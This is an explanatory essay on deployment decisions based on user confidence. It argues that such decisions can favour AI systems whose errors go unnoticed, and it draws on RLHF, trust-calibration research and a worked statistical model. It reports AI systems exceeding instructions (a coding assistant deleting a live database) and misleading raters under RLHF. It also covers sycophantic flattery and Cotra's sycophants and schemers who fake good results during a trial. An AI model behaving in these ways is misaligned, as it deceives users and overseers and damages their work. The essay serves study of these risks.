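# When User Confidence Decides Whether an AI System Is Deployed: Selection for Looking Reliable

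## What it means for user confidence to decide deployment

A deployment gate is any point at which someone, such as a company, public body or software developer, decides whether to release an AI system, expand its use, keep it or withdraw it. The test for that decision may or may not be written down. Some gates depend on measured performance, but many depend on how much the people who tried the system came to trust it. Gates based on trust create a selection problem, because a system can earn trust either by being right or by making errors that nobody notices.

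Suppose an office tries two drafting assistants for a month and plans to keep whichever one its staff trust more. Each assistant writes 200 letters. The first gets 20 wrong, mostly with obvious mistakes such as a misspelt name or an unfinished sentence, and staff catch 15. The second gets 30 wrong, but its mistakes are in fluent paragraphs, where a deadline is off by a week or a policy clause does not exist, and staff catch 6. Staff remember 15 errors from the first assistant and 6 from the second, so the office keeps the second.

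Reliability is how often a system performs correctly on the tasks people will use it for, judged against the truth or the outcome. The first assistant is 90% reliable and the second 85%. Apparent reliability is how reliable a system looks to a user who cannot check everything. It is 92.5% for the first assistant and 97% for the second, so the less reliable assistant looks more reliable. User confidence is the staff's belief that the next letter will be right, whether they report it in a survey or show it by sending letters unread. User approval is what the office records as a sign of that belief. In this office it is a vote; elsewhere it may be a rating, a signature, an accepted suggestion or a return visit.

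The office chose the worse assistant because the detection rate, the share of a system's errors that its users notice, was 75% for the first assistant and 20% for the second. Had the staff noticed half of each assistant's errors, they would still have missed many errors, but they would have counted 10 for the first and 15 for the second and kept the better one. Instead, they ended the month with poor trust calibration, meaning a poor match between how much they trust the system and how reliable it is. Every wrong letter they now send out is a case of overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

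*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, describes a real trial of this kind, with one product instead of two. The department gave staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, for the last three months of 2024. The pilot was part of the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which covered 20,000 employees. Of the 300 staff whose diaries the department analysed, 72% were satisfied and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. While 22% said they had encountered false or misleading information presented as fact, 43% said they had not and 11% did not know.

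The department also set a few people short tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst score the results blind on a five-point scale. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately than non-users (4 against 2.5), but did worse at analysing data in Excel (1.5 against 2.7) and far worse at making slides (1.5 against 5). Staff had noticed the problem with slides, and were satisfied in only 54% of the cases they logged. They had apparently missed the problem with data analysis, where satisfaction was at least 74%. Their diaries also recorded time saved on data analysis, although the observed Copilot users took about four and a half minutes longer than the others. The Excel and slide comparisons had only three people on each side, so the scores illustrate a gap between approval and accuracy but can't establish its size.

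Staff also learn little about some parts of reliability from a month's trial. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four of these from aviation and nuclear engineering: whether an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks) gives the same result when run again, whether it copes with reworded instructions or a failing tool, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures cause. An average success rate doesn't measure any of the four. Staff who have seen 200 letters may know roughly how good the average letter is without knowing how bad the worst in 10,000 would be.

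### The forms a gate takes

| Gate | What counts as approval | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot survey | Satisfaction after a trial period | Whether to roll the system out more widely |
| Customer sign-off | The client's formal acceptance | Whether a delivered system goes into use |
| A/B test | Ratings or behaviour of two randomly chosen groups, each given a different version | Which version to ship |
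| Public vote | Visitors' choices between two models' answers | Which model ranks higher |
| Renewal | Continued use, or staff asking for a product | Whether to keep paying or switch |
| Permission to act without review | A run of outputs that users accepted | Whether the system may act before anyone checks |

Sign-off often follows acceptance testing, in which the customer, or someone acting for the customer, tests a delivered system before using it. A/B tests compare versions at a larger scale than any pilot can. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model did well in A/B tests, but the company had to withdraw it in April 2025 because it flattered users. Staff preference can decide whether a customer renews, even after a large commitment. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Is Wowing Office Workers, Posing a Problem for Microsoft* (2025) reports that the drugmaker Amgen announced plans to buy Copilot for 20,000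 employees, and that thirteen months later its employees were using ChatGPT. Amgen had seen the technology improve, and staff had said it helped with research and with summarising scientific documents. A senior vice president praised it as "fun to use".

Permission to act without review differs from the other gates in the table because it removes the checks that later approval would depend on. A user who grants it is in the position of the "blind" user in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of systems that are strong on some tasks and weak on neighbouring ones. The blind user must decide whether to rely on the system before knowing how well it handles the particular task, as with a subscription or a use-it-by-default policy. In the model, this user adopts the system whenever its expected benefit over all tasks is at least zero, and then relies on it for the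 weak tasks too.

Gates of these kinds are common. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had AI agents in use or in pilots. Fifteen used no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known right answers) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the 27 AI product companies surveyed for *AlphaEval* (2026), 7 had no explicit evaluation criteria and 17 had little confidence that their model updates improved their products. By contrast, *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a gate in which the organisation sets a reliability target, finds the cheapest form of human oversight that meets it, and then tests the AI system with that oversight on cases it had held back.

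Approval can affect a system at four points: during training, when someone chooses among candidates, at release, and at retirement. At each point it exerts selection pressure, meaning that repeated choices tend to make some traits more common among the systems that survive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares this process to evolution, with developers, consumers and regulators influencing which models people use, ban or copy. The trait that spreads may be one that nobody meant to choose. In an experiment on AI-written text, *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants consistently picked models that scored above the pool's average on an index of how attractive the writing was. The four approvals are also not independent checks, because users may overlook the same kind of error each time, in which case the release decision will not catch what training let through.

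### How approval enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people, rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, often by showing people two answers and recording which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they repeatedly adjust the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. An answer's correctness, which experts without a time limit can establish at great expense, can differ from the judgement of a person who has only a few minutes to check it, and both can differ from the reward model's score. Training directly optimises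 only the score. Because the reward model learned from human raters, the score reflects their mistakes, and hurried raters tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. Sycophancy here means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else.

### Three claims of different strength

Critics of user gates may be making any of three claims, and evidence for a weaker claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a stronger one.

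The weakest is overstatement, meaning that users trust the chosen system more than its reliability warrants. To show this, we need to compare how often users believe the system is right with how often it is right on the same tasks. In the imaginary office, those figures would be about 97% and 85%. Overstatement alone does not mean that anyone chose badly, since people can overrate the best candidate available.

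Divergence is the claim that selection raises apparent reliability faster than actual reliability. Testing it requires comparing systems before and after selection, or under weaker and stronger selection. Wen and colleagues stated in advance that if RLHF had this effect, approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, and people would more often mistake wrong answers for right ones. In their three set-ups, approval rose by between 6 and 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

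Decline is the stronger claim that selection lowers reliability itself. Models also improve for reasons unrelated to selection, so reliability could rise every year even if choosing by approval kept it below what the same candidates offered. Testing for decline therefore means comparing the chosen system with its alternatives, whether these are the version it replaced or the rivals it beat. One bad choice, such as the office's, is not enough, because any imperfect test sometimes favors the worse candidate. Selection must leave users with lower reliability on average. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) provides data for this kind of comparison. Of the four chatbot personas it compared, the one that best resisted pressure to switch to incorrect answers received significantly lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three. An office choosing by those ratings would have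 rejected that persona, although the quality of participants' finished writing did not differ significantly between personas.

### Where the worry comes from

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes people using a metric to improve a system until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". When the metric is user approval, "ineffective" fits divergence and "harmful" fits decline.

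Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applied the idea to machine learning. Christiano argued that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, than for goals that aren't, such as helping Bob work out whether he should. He thought machine learning widens this gap because it can search through vastly more strategies for achieving whatever people measure. Correcting the measures helps for a while, until the systems become too complex for people to see what needs correcting.

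The second half of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence, and a careless test for niceness can make matters worse. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. In the example of the office with two assistants, the less reliable assistant can win even if neither wants anything.

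*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) offers a closer parallel to the office. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no CVs or references and must judge applicants by a work trial of the child's own design. The applicants include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short run; and schemers, who want the money and power for themselves. If the child asks applicants to explain their strategies, the job goes to whoever sounds best to an eight-year-old. If the child picks the applicant who makes the same decisions the child would, the company is run as an eight-year-old would run it. The child can also use the office's method, which is to give several candidates temporary control for a long period and hire the one under whom things seemed to go best.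 This fails too, because sycophants and schemers can both make things seem to go well for as long as the trial lasts.

Cotra used the child to represent people training a very powerful model, which might outclass them as an adult outclasses a child. She also noted that optimists reply that advanced models may behave more like tools than like applicants with plans. In their view, rewarding honest answers where people can check them may produce a model that is honest where they cannot, and developers might also reward models for exposing one another's misconduct. The analogy applies to an ordinary deployment gate only as far as the users resemble the child, and they clearly differ in one respect, because office staff have written such letters themselves.

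### Why organisations let users decide

Users know things about their own work that the builders of general tests cannot. One of the voice-agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to fit its product to each client's own tools and local way of speaking, which made a standard benchmark infeasible. In regulated fields without public data, experts needed months to collect and label test cases. Many of the teams also had skilled people check each output before it was acted on, as when engineers decide whether to carry out an agent's recommendation. Approval from such users is more informative than a satisfaction score because they are likely to catch a larger share of errors.

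Formal testing can fail too. Rabanser and colleagues point to two systems that internal assessments had found capable before they failed: a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They also cite a survey by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. People who worry about errors have a reason to look for them. Users can also dislike flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants rated a chatbot and chose whether to keep it for a later task, and they disliked one that was more sycophantic than the standard model. That result does not show whether they would have preferred a chatbot less sycophantic than the standard model.

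Users also live with the results. A clerk who signs a letter has more at stake if it gives a wrong deadline than a benchmark's designer does. But this corrects a bad choice only if the consequences appear in time and reach the person who approved the system. Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents whose mistakes surface only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. A one-month pilot would end before most of those appeared.

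## How users come to trust an AI system, and how closely trust follows reliability

Users first form an impression of what an AI system can do from a small sample of its answers, then rely on that impression for work that nobody has checked. Psychologists and engineers studied this process in users of autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could hurt them.

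According to Lee and See, people form beliefs about a system from their own experience and its reputation, and those beliefs shape their trust, which is an attitude. Trust leads to an intention to rely on the system, which leads to actual reliance if circumstances allow. For example, operators who trust an automatic controller may still leave it off because they don't have time to engage it. A deployment gate based on return visits therefore measures something different from one based on survey scores.

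The beliefs behind users' trust can rest on a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Users can rarely inspect how a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) works, so they mostly infer this from its performance.

Users also bring expectations about how an AI system will behave. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. That assumption works well enough for people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add, but it works less well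 for language models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes how a small change in a question's phrasing or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability with three properties.

Calibration concerns the overall level of trust. If staff expect a drafting assistant to get 95% of letters right and it gets 85% right, they overtrust it by 10 points. If they expect 70%, they distrust it by 15.

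Resolution is how finely users' trust reflects differences in a system's capability. Suppose one assistant gets 70% of letters right and another gets 90%, but staff expect 82% from the first and 84% from the second. Their trust has low resolution, because it differs by only 2 points when reliability differs by 20.

Specificity is how closely trust follows differences in reliability between a system's functions and changes in its reliability over time. An assistant might get 98% of acknowledgements right but only 72% of letters that quote a policy, which averages 85% if it writes equal numbers of each. Staff who expect 85% accuracy from every letter are right about the average, but they overtrust the policy letters by 13 points and undertrust the acknowledgements by 13. If the assistant's accuracy drops to 50% in the week after a policy changes and staff still expect 85%, their trust has low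 temporal specificity.

Resolution matters more than calibration when staff choose between systems, because staff who overrate every candidate equally will still pick the best one. But if staff expect nearly the same from a good system and a poor one, a few conspicuous errors can lead them to rank the poor one higher. Low specificity causes problems later, when staff give the chosen system work that it does badly.

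Misplaced trust can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little, errors that Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in 1997. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

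### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how a model's answer to one question affects a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. They call the rule people use to form this belief the "human generalization function".

The researchers asked paid online participants how likely a language model was to get a question right. They then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. In a pilot, for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one changed nobody's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they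 trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, so that they could use more pairs like those. They collected 18,972 examples.

People generalised consistently enough that, given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT could identify which was which about 81% of the time, against 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would be more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour did little to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

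These beliefs matter because people give a model the questions they expect it to get right. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models. One gets every arithmetic question right and everything else wrong. The other also gets multivariable calculus right, but fails on single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first can only do arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. The user would then give the first model only arithmetic questions and the second all three kinds. If there are equal numbers of each kind, the first model gets 100% of its questions right and the second gets 67%. They proved that a reversal like this is possible whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, provided that neither gets everything right or everything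 wrong.

They then tested eight real models. The score for each question was *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the user's belief that the answer will be correct, and *α* is the weight on mistakes. They averaged each model's scores and divided the result by the highest possible average. Each *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least *α*/(1 + *α*) confident, so the threshold is 50% when *α* = 1 and 99% when *α* = 99. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the lowest at 99% (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest (0.392).

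Vafa and colleagues concluded that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high, but the evidence is fairly weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is small, and BERT predicted people's beliefs about the eight models, since nobody had used the models and reported what they expected. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, and people's predicted confidence in those answers was a little over 60% for both models. The score also doesn't depend on how many wrong answers there are, so GPT-4 could score lower than Alpaca and still give its users fewer of them. The result supports overstatement, and the mathematics shows one way decline could happen, but the experiment didn't find decline.

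All eight models are now obsolete, so their ranking is weak evidence about current systems. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of how people generalise from errors, this time with money at stake. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with their own prompts, and win 50 cents for each success.

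Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who took the tool's record at face value and cared only about expected winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25. The bids had low resolution, falling by only 22% between the best and worst groups while the tool's success rate fell by 44%. Some of the caution in bidding was reasonable, because ten diagrams are a small sample and participants may have doubted their own prompts. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones (23 cents against 25), although Anthis and colleagues had expected easy failures to put people off more, as earlier studies of simpler systems suggested.

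### What raises confidence without raising accuracy

Users respond to more than a system's performance. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. The way a system presents its answers may partly explain this.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared a language model with people who were paid for persuading others. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions for a reward. Some took it alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

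When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Claude's advantage was larger for wrong answers (45.7% compared with 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% compared with 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy was 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did.

Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the messages that could explain the difference. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14, and used harder vocabulary. Length seemed to matter when considered alone, but not alongside other features. Claude's use of words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", was the only feature that still explained part of its advantage, accounting for about 1.4 of the roughly 8 points. Cautious words such as "maybe" made no measurable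 difference. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used words of extreme certainty more often than Claude did, but had no significant overall advantage over human persuaders. So expressed certainty probably helps to persuade people, but most of Claude's advantage came from something else.

A system's explanations can also raise confidence in wrong answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, note that people sometimes take an explanation as a general sign of competence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found mixed results. Two common kinds of explanation, which highlight the features behind an answer or show similar examples, generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. An explanation also may not describe how the system reached its answer. Afroogh, Ahmed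 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that many explanation tools build a second, simpler model that only approximates the original, and they would rather have experts verify the system's outputs.

Experienced users can misread explanations too. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 skilled players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then gave a final one after seeing suggestions from two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score. Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. The confidence scores were little help. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence and another answered nitrogen,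 correctly, with 87%. When players and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers would have worked about as well as chance. Some explanations were useful, though. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

### When experience corrects trust

Real users see far more than one answer, so their trust could move closer to a system's reliability over time. This happened to some extent in the quiz, where Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. The change came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. After catching Claude in an error this way, people went along with it 60.5% of the time,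 compared with 72.6% otherwise. A partner that argues for the wrong answer half the time gives users many more chances to notice errors than an assistant that gets one letter in ten wrong.

Users who don't see whether an AI system was right may learn very little from experience about how far to trust it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 UK adults, none of them dermatologists, to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. The researchers did not show them the true diagnoses, and their trust came no closer to the system's accuracy as they worked through the cases. How closely trust matched accuracy depended much more on which set of 15 cases participants got than on what the researchers had told them about the system beforehand. The trivia players, by contrast, could see during play whether their AI teammates were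 right, and their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

These three experiments differ too much to compare strictly, but all fit the idea that experience improves trust only when users find out which answers were wrong. If training on human preferences makes errors harder to notice, it will also slow this learning.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An acceptance rate doesn't show whether users do this. For example, two people might each disagree with a system in 100 cases, where the system is right in 60 and the person is right in 40.

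| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 60% |
| Final answers right, out of 100 | 80 | 40 |

Both accept the advice 60% of the time, but the first user ends up with twice as many right answers.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that tell such users apart. Each person answers alone, sees the advice, then answers again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the right answer. The first user in the table scores 83% and 75% on these measures, and the second scores 50% and 25%. Cases where the person and the system agreed from the start don't count,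 because nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI adviser. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that people were good at recognising wrong advice but relied too little on correct advice. But that means participants followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as correct advice, so they may have hardly been able to tell the two apart and mostly kept their first answer. That was not unreasonable, since the researchers had chosen reviews on which the adviser was right only half the time.

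When the adviser highlighted the words behind its verdict, people followed correct advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.6%. They had become somewhat better at telling the two apart, but their average trust rating was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, against 4.45 for the group without explanations. A trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement. In the skin-lesion study, participants also had trouble distinguishing between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and estimating its accuracy, so a high score on one such question may only reflect a good general impression.

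Researchers have not settled on one way to measure how closely trust follows reliability. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten measured whether people's final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the system's influence made people's decisions better or worse. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the system, and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the advice was right. Because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, the evidence comes mostly from people unlike the users whose confidence decides whether a real system is deployed.

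The usual procedure may make users look more careful than they are. In twenty of the experiments, people answered before they saw any advice, and Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that committing to an answer first reduces overreliance. Office staff who open a finished draft have not committed to an answer, so they may accept more errors than people in these experiments did.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the more basic objection that judging whether trust is well calibrated requires knowing which outputs were correct, and for many decisions nobody knows. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take before a storm. The tool correctly names the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the tool's answer, but distance was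 the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Finding a deadline in a letter is one such problem, but advising someone whether to send the letter may not be.

### Giving up on a good system

Users can also trust a system too little, often because they see it make errors. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms often lead operators to neglect a warning system. These false alarms typically occur because the designers did not consider how rare the problem was. Suppose one batch in 1,000 at a factory is faulty, and an alarm catches every faulty batch but also goes off for 1% of the good ones. In 1,000 batches it will sound about 11 times, and about 10 of those will be false alarms. Operators who notice the alarm only when it sounds will see it fail most of the time, even though it is correct for about 99% of batches.

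*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* reports a similar result from forecasting experiments published in 2015. People became especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Anthis and colleagues describe people dropping simple algorithmic tools after minor mistakes that they would have forgiven in a human adviser, but also cite studies in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Where aversion does occur, a gate based on user confidence can reject the better system, as in the earlier example, where the office lost its more reliable assistant because that assistant's mistakes were easy to see.

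Dropping a system after a bad mistake is not always wrong, however. In the trivia tournaments, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering some questions on its own. One team did so immediately after its AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it active. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, when the AI may already have lost them points, and too early in another 18%, by an average of almost ten questions in a twenty-question game. The one team that lost points by muting was a strong team that muted too aggressively.

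## What choosing by confidence does to reliability: a worked model

A small model shows when choosing by user confidence leads to overstatement, when it leads to divergence and when it leads to decline. Each candidate system in a pool has a reliability, *R*, and an appearance, *A*. Appearance covers everything that impresses users without making the system right more often, such as fluency and polish. Both *R* and *A* are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a candidate with *R* = 1 is one standard deviation more reliable than average.

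Users' confidence in a candidate is

*C* = 0.5*R* + 0.8*A* + noise

The noise stands for luck, such as which tasks came up during the trial. It averages 0 and has a variance of 0.11. The weights are invented and describe users who respond to reliability, but more to appearance. If *R* and *A* are independent, the variance of *C* is 0.25 + 0.64 + 0.11 = 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

### When appearance and reliability are unrelated

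Suppose *R* and *A* are independent, and an organisation tries ten candidates and keeps the one its users trust most. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve is 1.54 on average, according to a table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the winner's confidence score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected score on each other quality is 1.54 times that quality's covariance with *C*, which here equals the quality's weight. On average, the winner is therefore 0.77 standard deviations above the mean in reliability (0.5 × 1.54) and 1.23 in appearance (0.8 × 1.54).

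Suppose the average candidate gets 85% of letters right, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The winner gets about 88% right. Users will expect about 91% if they take their confidence at face value and assume that a system 1.54 standard deviations above average in confidence is equally far above average in reliability. The 3-point gap is overstatement. There is also divergence, because selection raised apparent reliability by 6 points and actual reliability by 3. There is no decline, because the winner is better than a candidate picked at random. The gate captures half of the possible gain, because an organisation that could see *R* directly would have chosen a system that was right about 91% of the time.

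Trying more candidates makes the chosen one more reliable, but it also widens the gap between the reliability users expect and what they get. The candidate chosen from 100 is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean in confidence but only 1.25 above it in reliability, so users would expect 95% and get 90%. With only two candidates, the more reliable one is chosen two times out of three. An office like the one that kept the worse drafting assistant would therefore make that mistake a third of the time, even though the gate improves reliability on average.

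Overstatement can occur even if users don't care about appearance. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options all have a true value of zero, and someone estimates each with an unbiased error of one standard deviation. On average, the option with the highest estimate looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, because it is the one with the most favourable error. For the same reason, the versions that companies launch after A/B tests tend to perform better in the test than they do later.

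Users could correct for this if they knew how their confidence related to reliability. In the model, each extra unit of confidence predicts only half a unit of reliability, so they would halve the winner's confidence score of 1.54, expect a reliability of 0.77 and be right on average. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of correction, which shrinks each estimate towards what people would have expected beforehand.

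The correction fixes users' beliefs but doesn't improve their choice, because halving every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking. To choose better, users need information that separates reliability from appearance. If someone measured appearance and subtracted 0.8*A* from every candidate's score, the winner's reliability would rise from 0.77 to 1.28.

### When appearance comes at the cost of reliability

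Now suppose that the more impressive candidates tend to be less reliable, with a correlation of −0.7 between *R* and *A*. The covariance of reliability with confidence becomes 0.5 − (0.8 × 0.7) = −0.06. The standard deviation of confidence falls to 0.66 because the two qualities partly cancel. The winner's expected reliability is 1.54 × (−0.06 ÷ 0.66), or about −0.14. Reliability therefore declines, because users on average pick a system slightly less reliable than the average candidate.

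| Correlation of *R* and *A* | Winner's *R*, best of 10 | Winner's *R*, best of 100 | Winner's *A*, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.91 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| −0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| −0.625 | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |
| −0.7 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 1.04 |
| −0.9 | −0.64 | −1.04 | 1.02 |

Selection starts to lower reliability when the correlation between reliability and appearance falls below −0.625, which is minus the ratio of the weight on reliability to the weight on appearance (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Below that point, a larger pool of candidates makes the result worse. The winner's appearance hardly changes down the table, so users would see an equally impressive system whether selection had helped or harmed them.

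The threshold depends on the users as well as the candidates. If users gave reliability and appearance equal weight, no correlation could make reliability decline, because the threshold would be −1. If they gave reliability a weight of only 0.2, a correlation below −0.25 would be enough. Users who can check what they are given therefore have some protection even where the trade-off is severe. Evidence that users discount flattery would also justify a lower threshold.

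### What could make the correlation negative

One possible cause is that developers divide limited effort between the two qualities. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a standard economic account of this problem, in which workers have several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them. It begins with proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

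In one version of their model, a homeowner hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. For a fixed fee, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and detail. Once the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on detail costs the contractor part of that bonus, so the contractor stops attending to detail altogether. The best contract in this case has no bonus, even if punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

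A developer whose sales depend on user approval is in a similar position. Users always see whether a paragraph reads well, but rarely whether anyone checked that the policy clause in it exists. But the developer's position differs from the contractor's in two important ways. Users notice some errors, so approval rewards reliability to a degree. And in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker's total effort can grow, though the burden on the worker grows with it, so a reward can lead to extra work as well as divert existing effort.

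They also considered tasks where effort on the measured one makes the unmeasured one easier, which strengthens the case for rewarding the measured task. Some work on AI systems is probably like this. For example, a search tool that finds the actual policy would make a letter both more accurate and more convincing.

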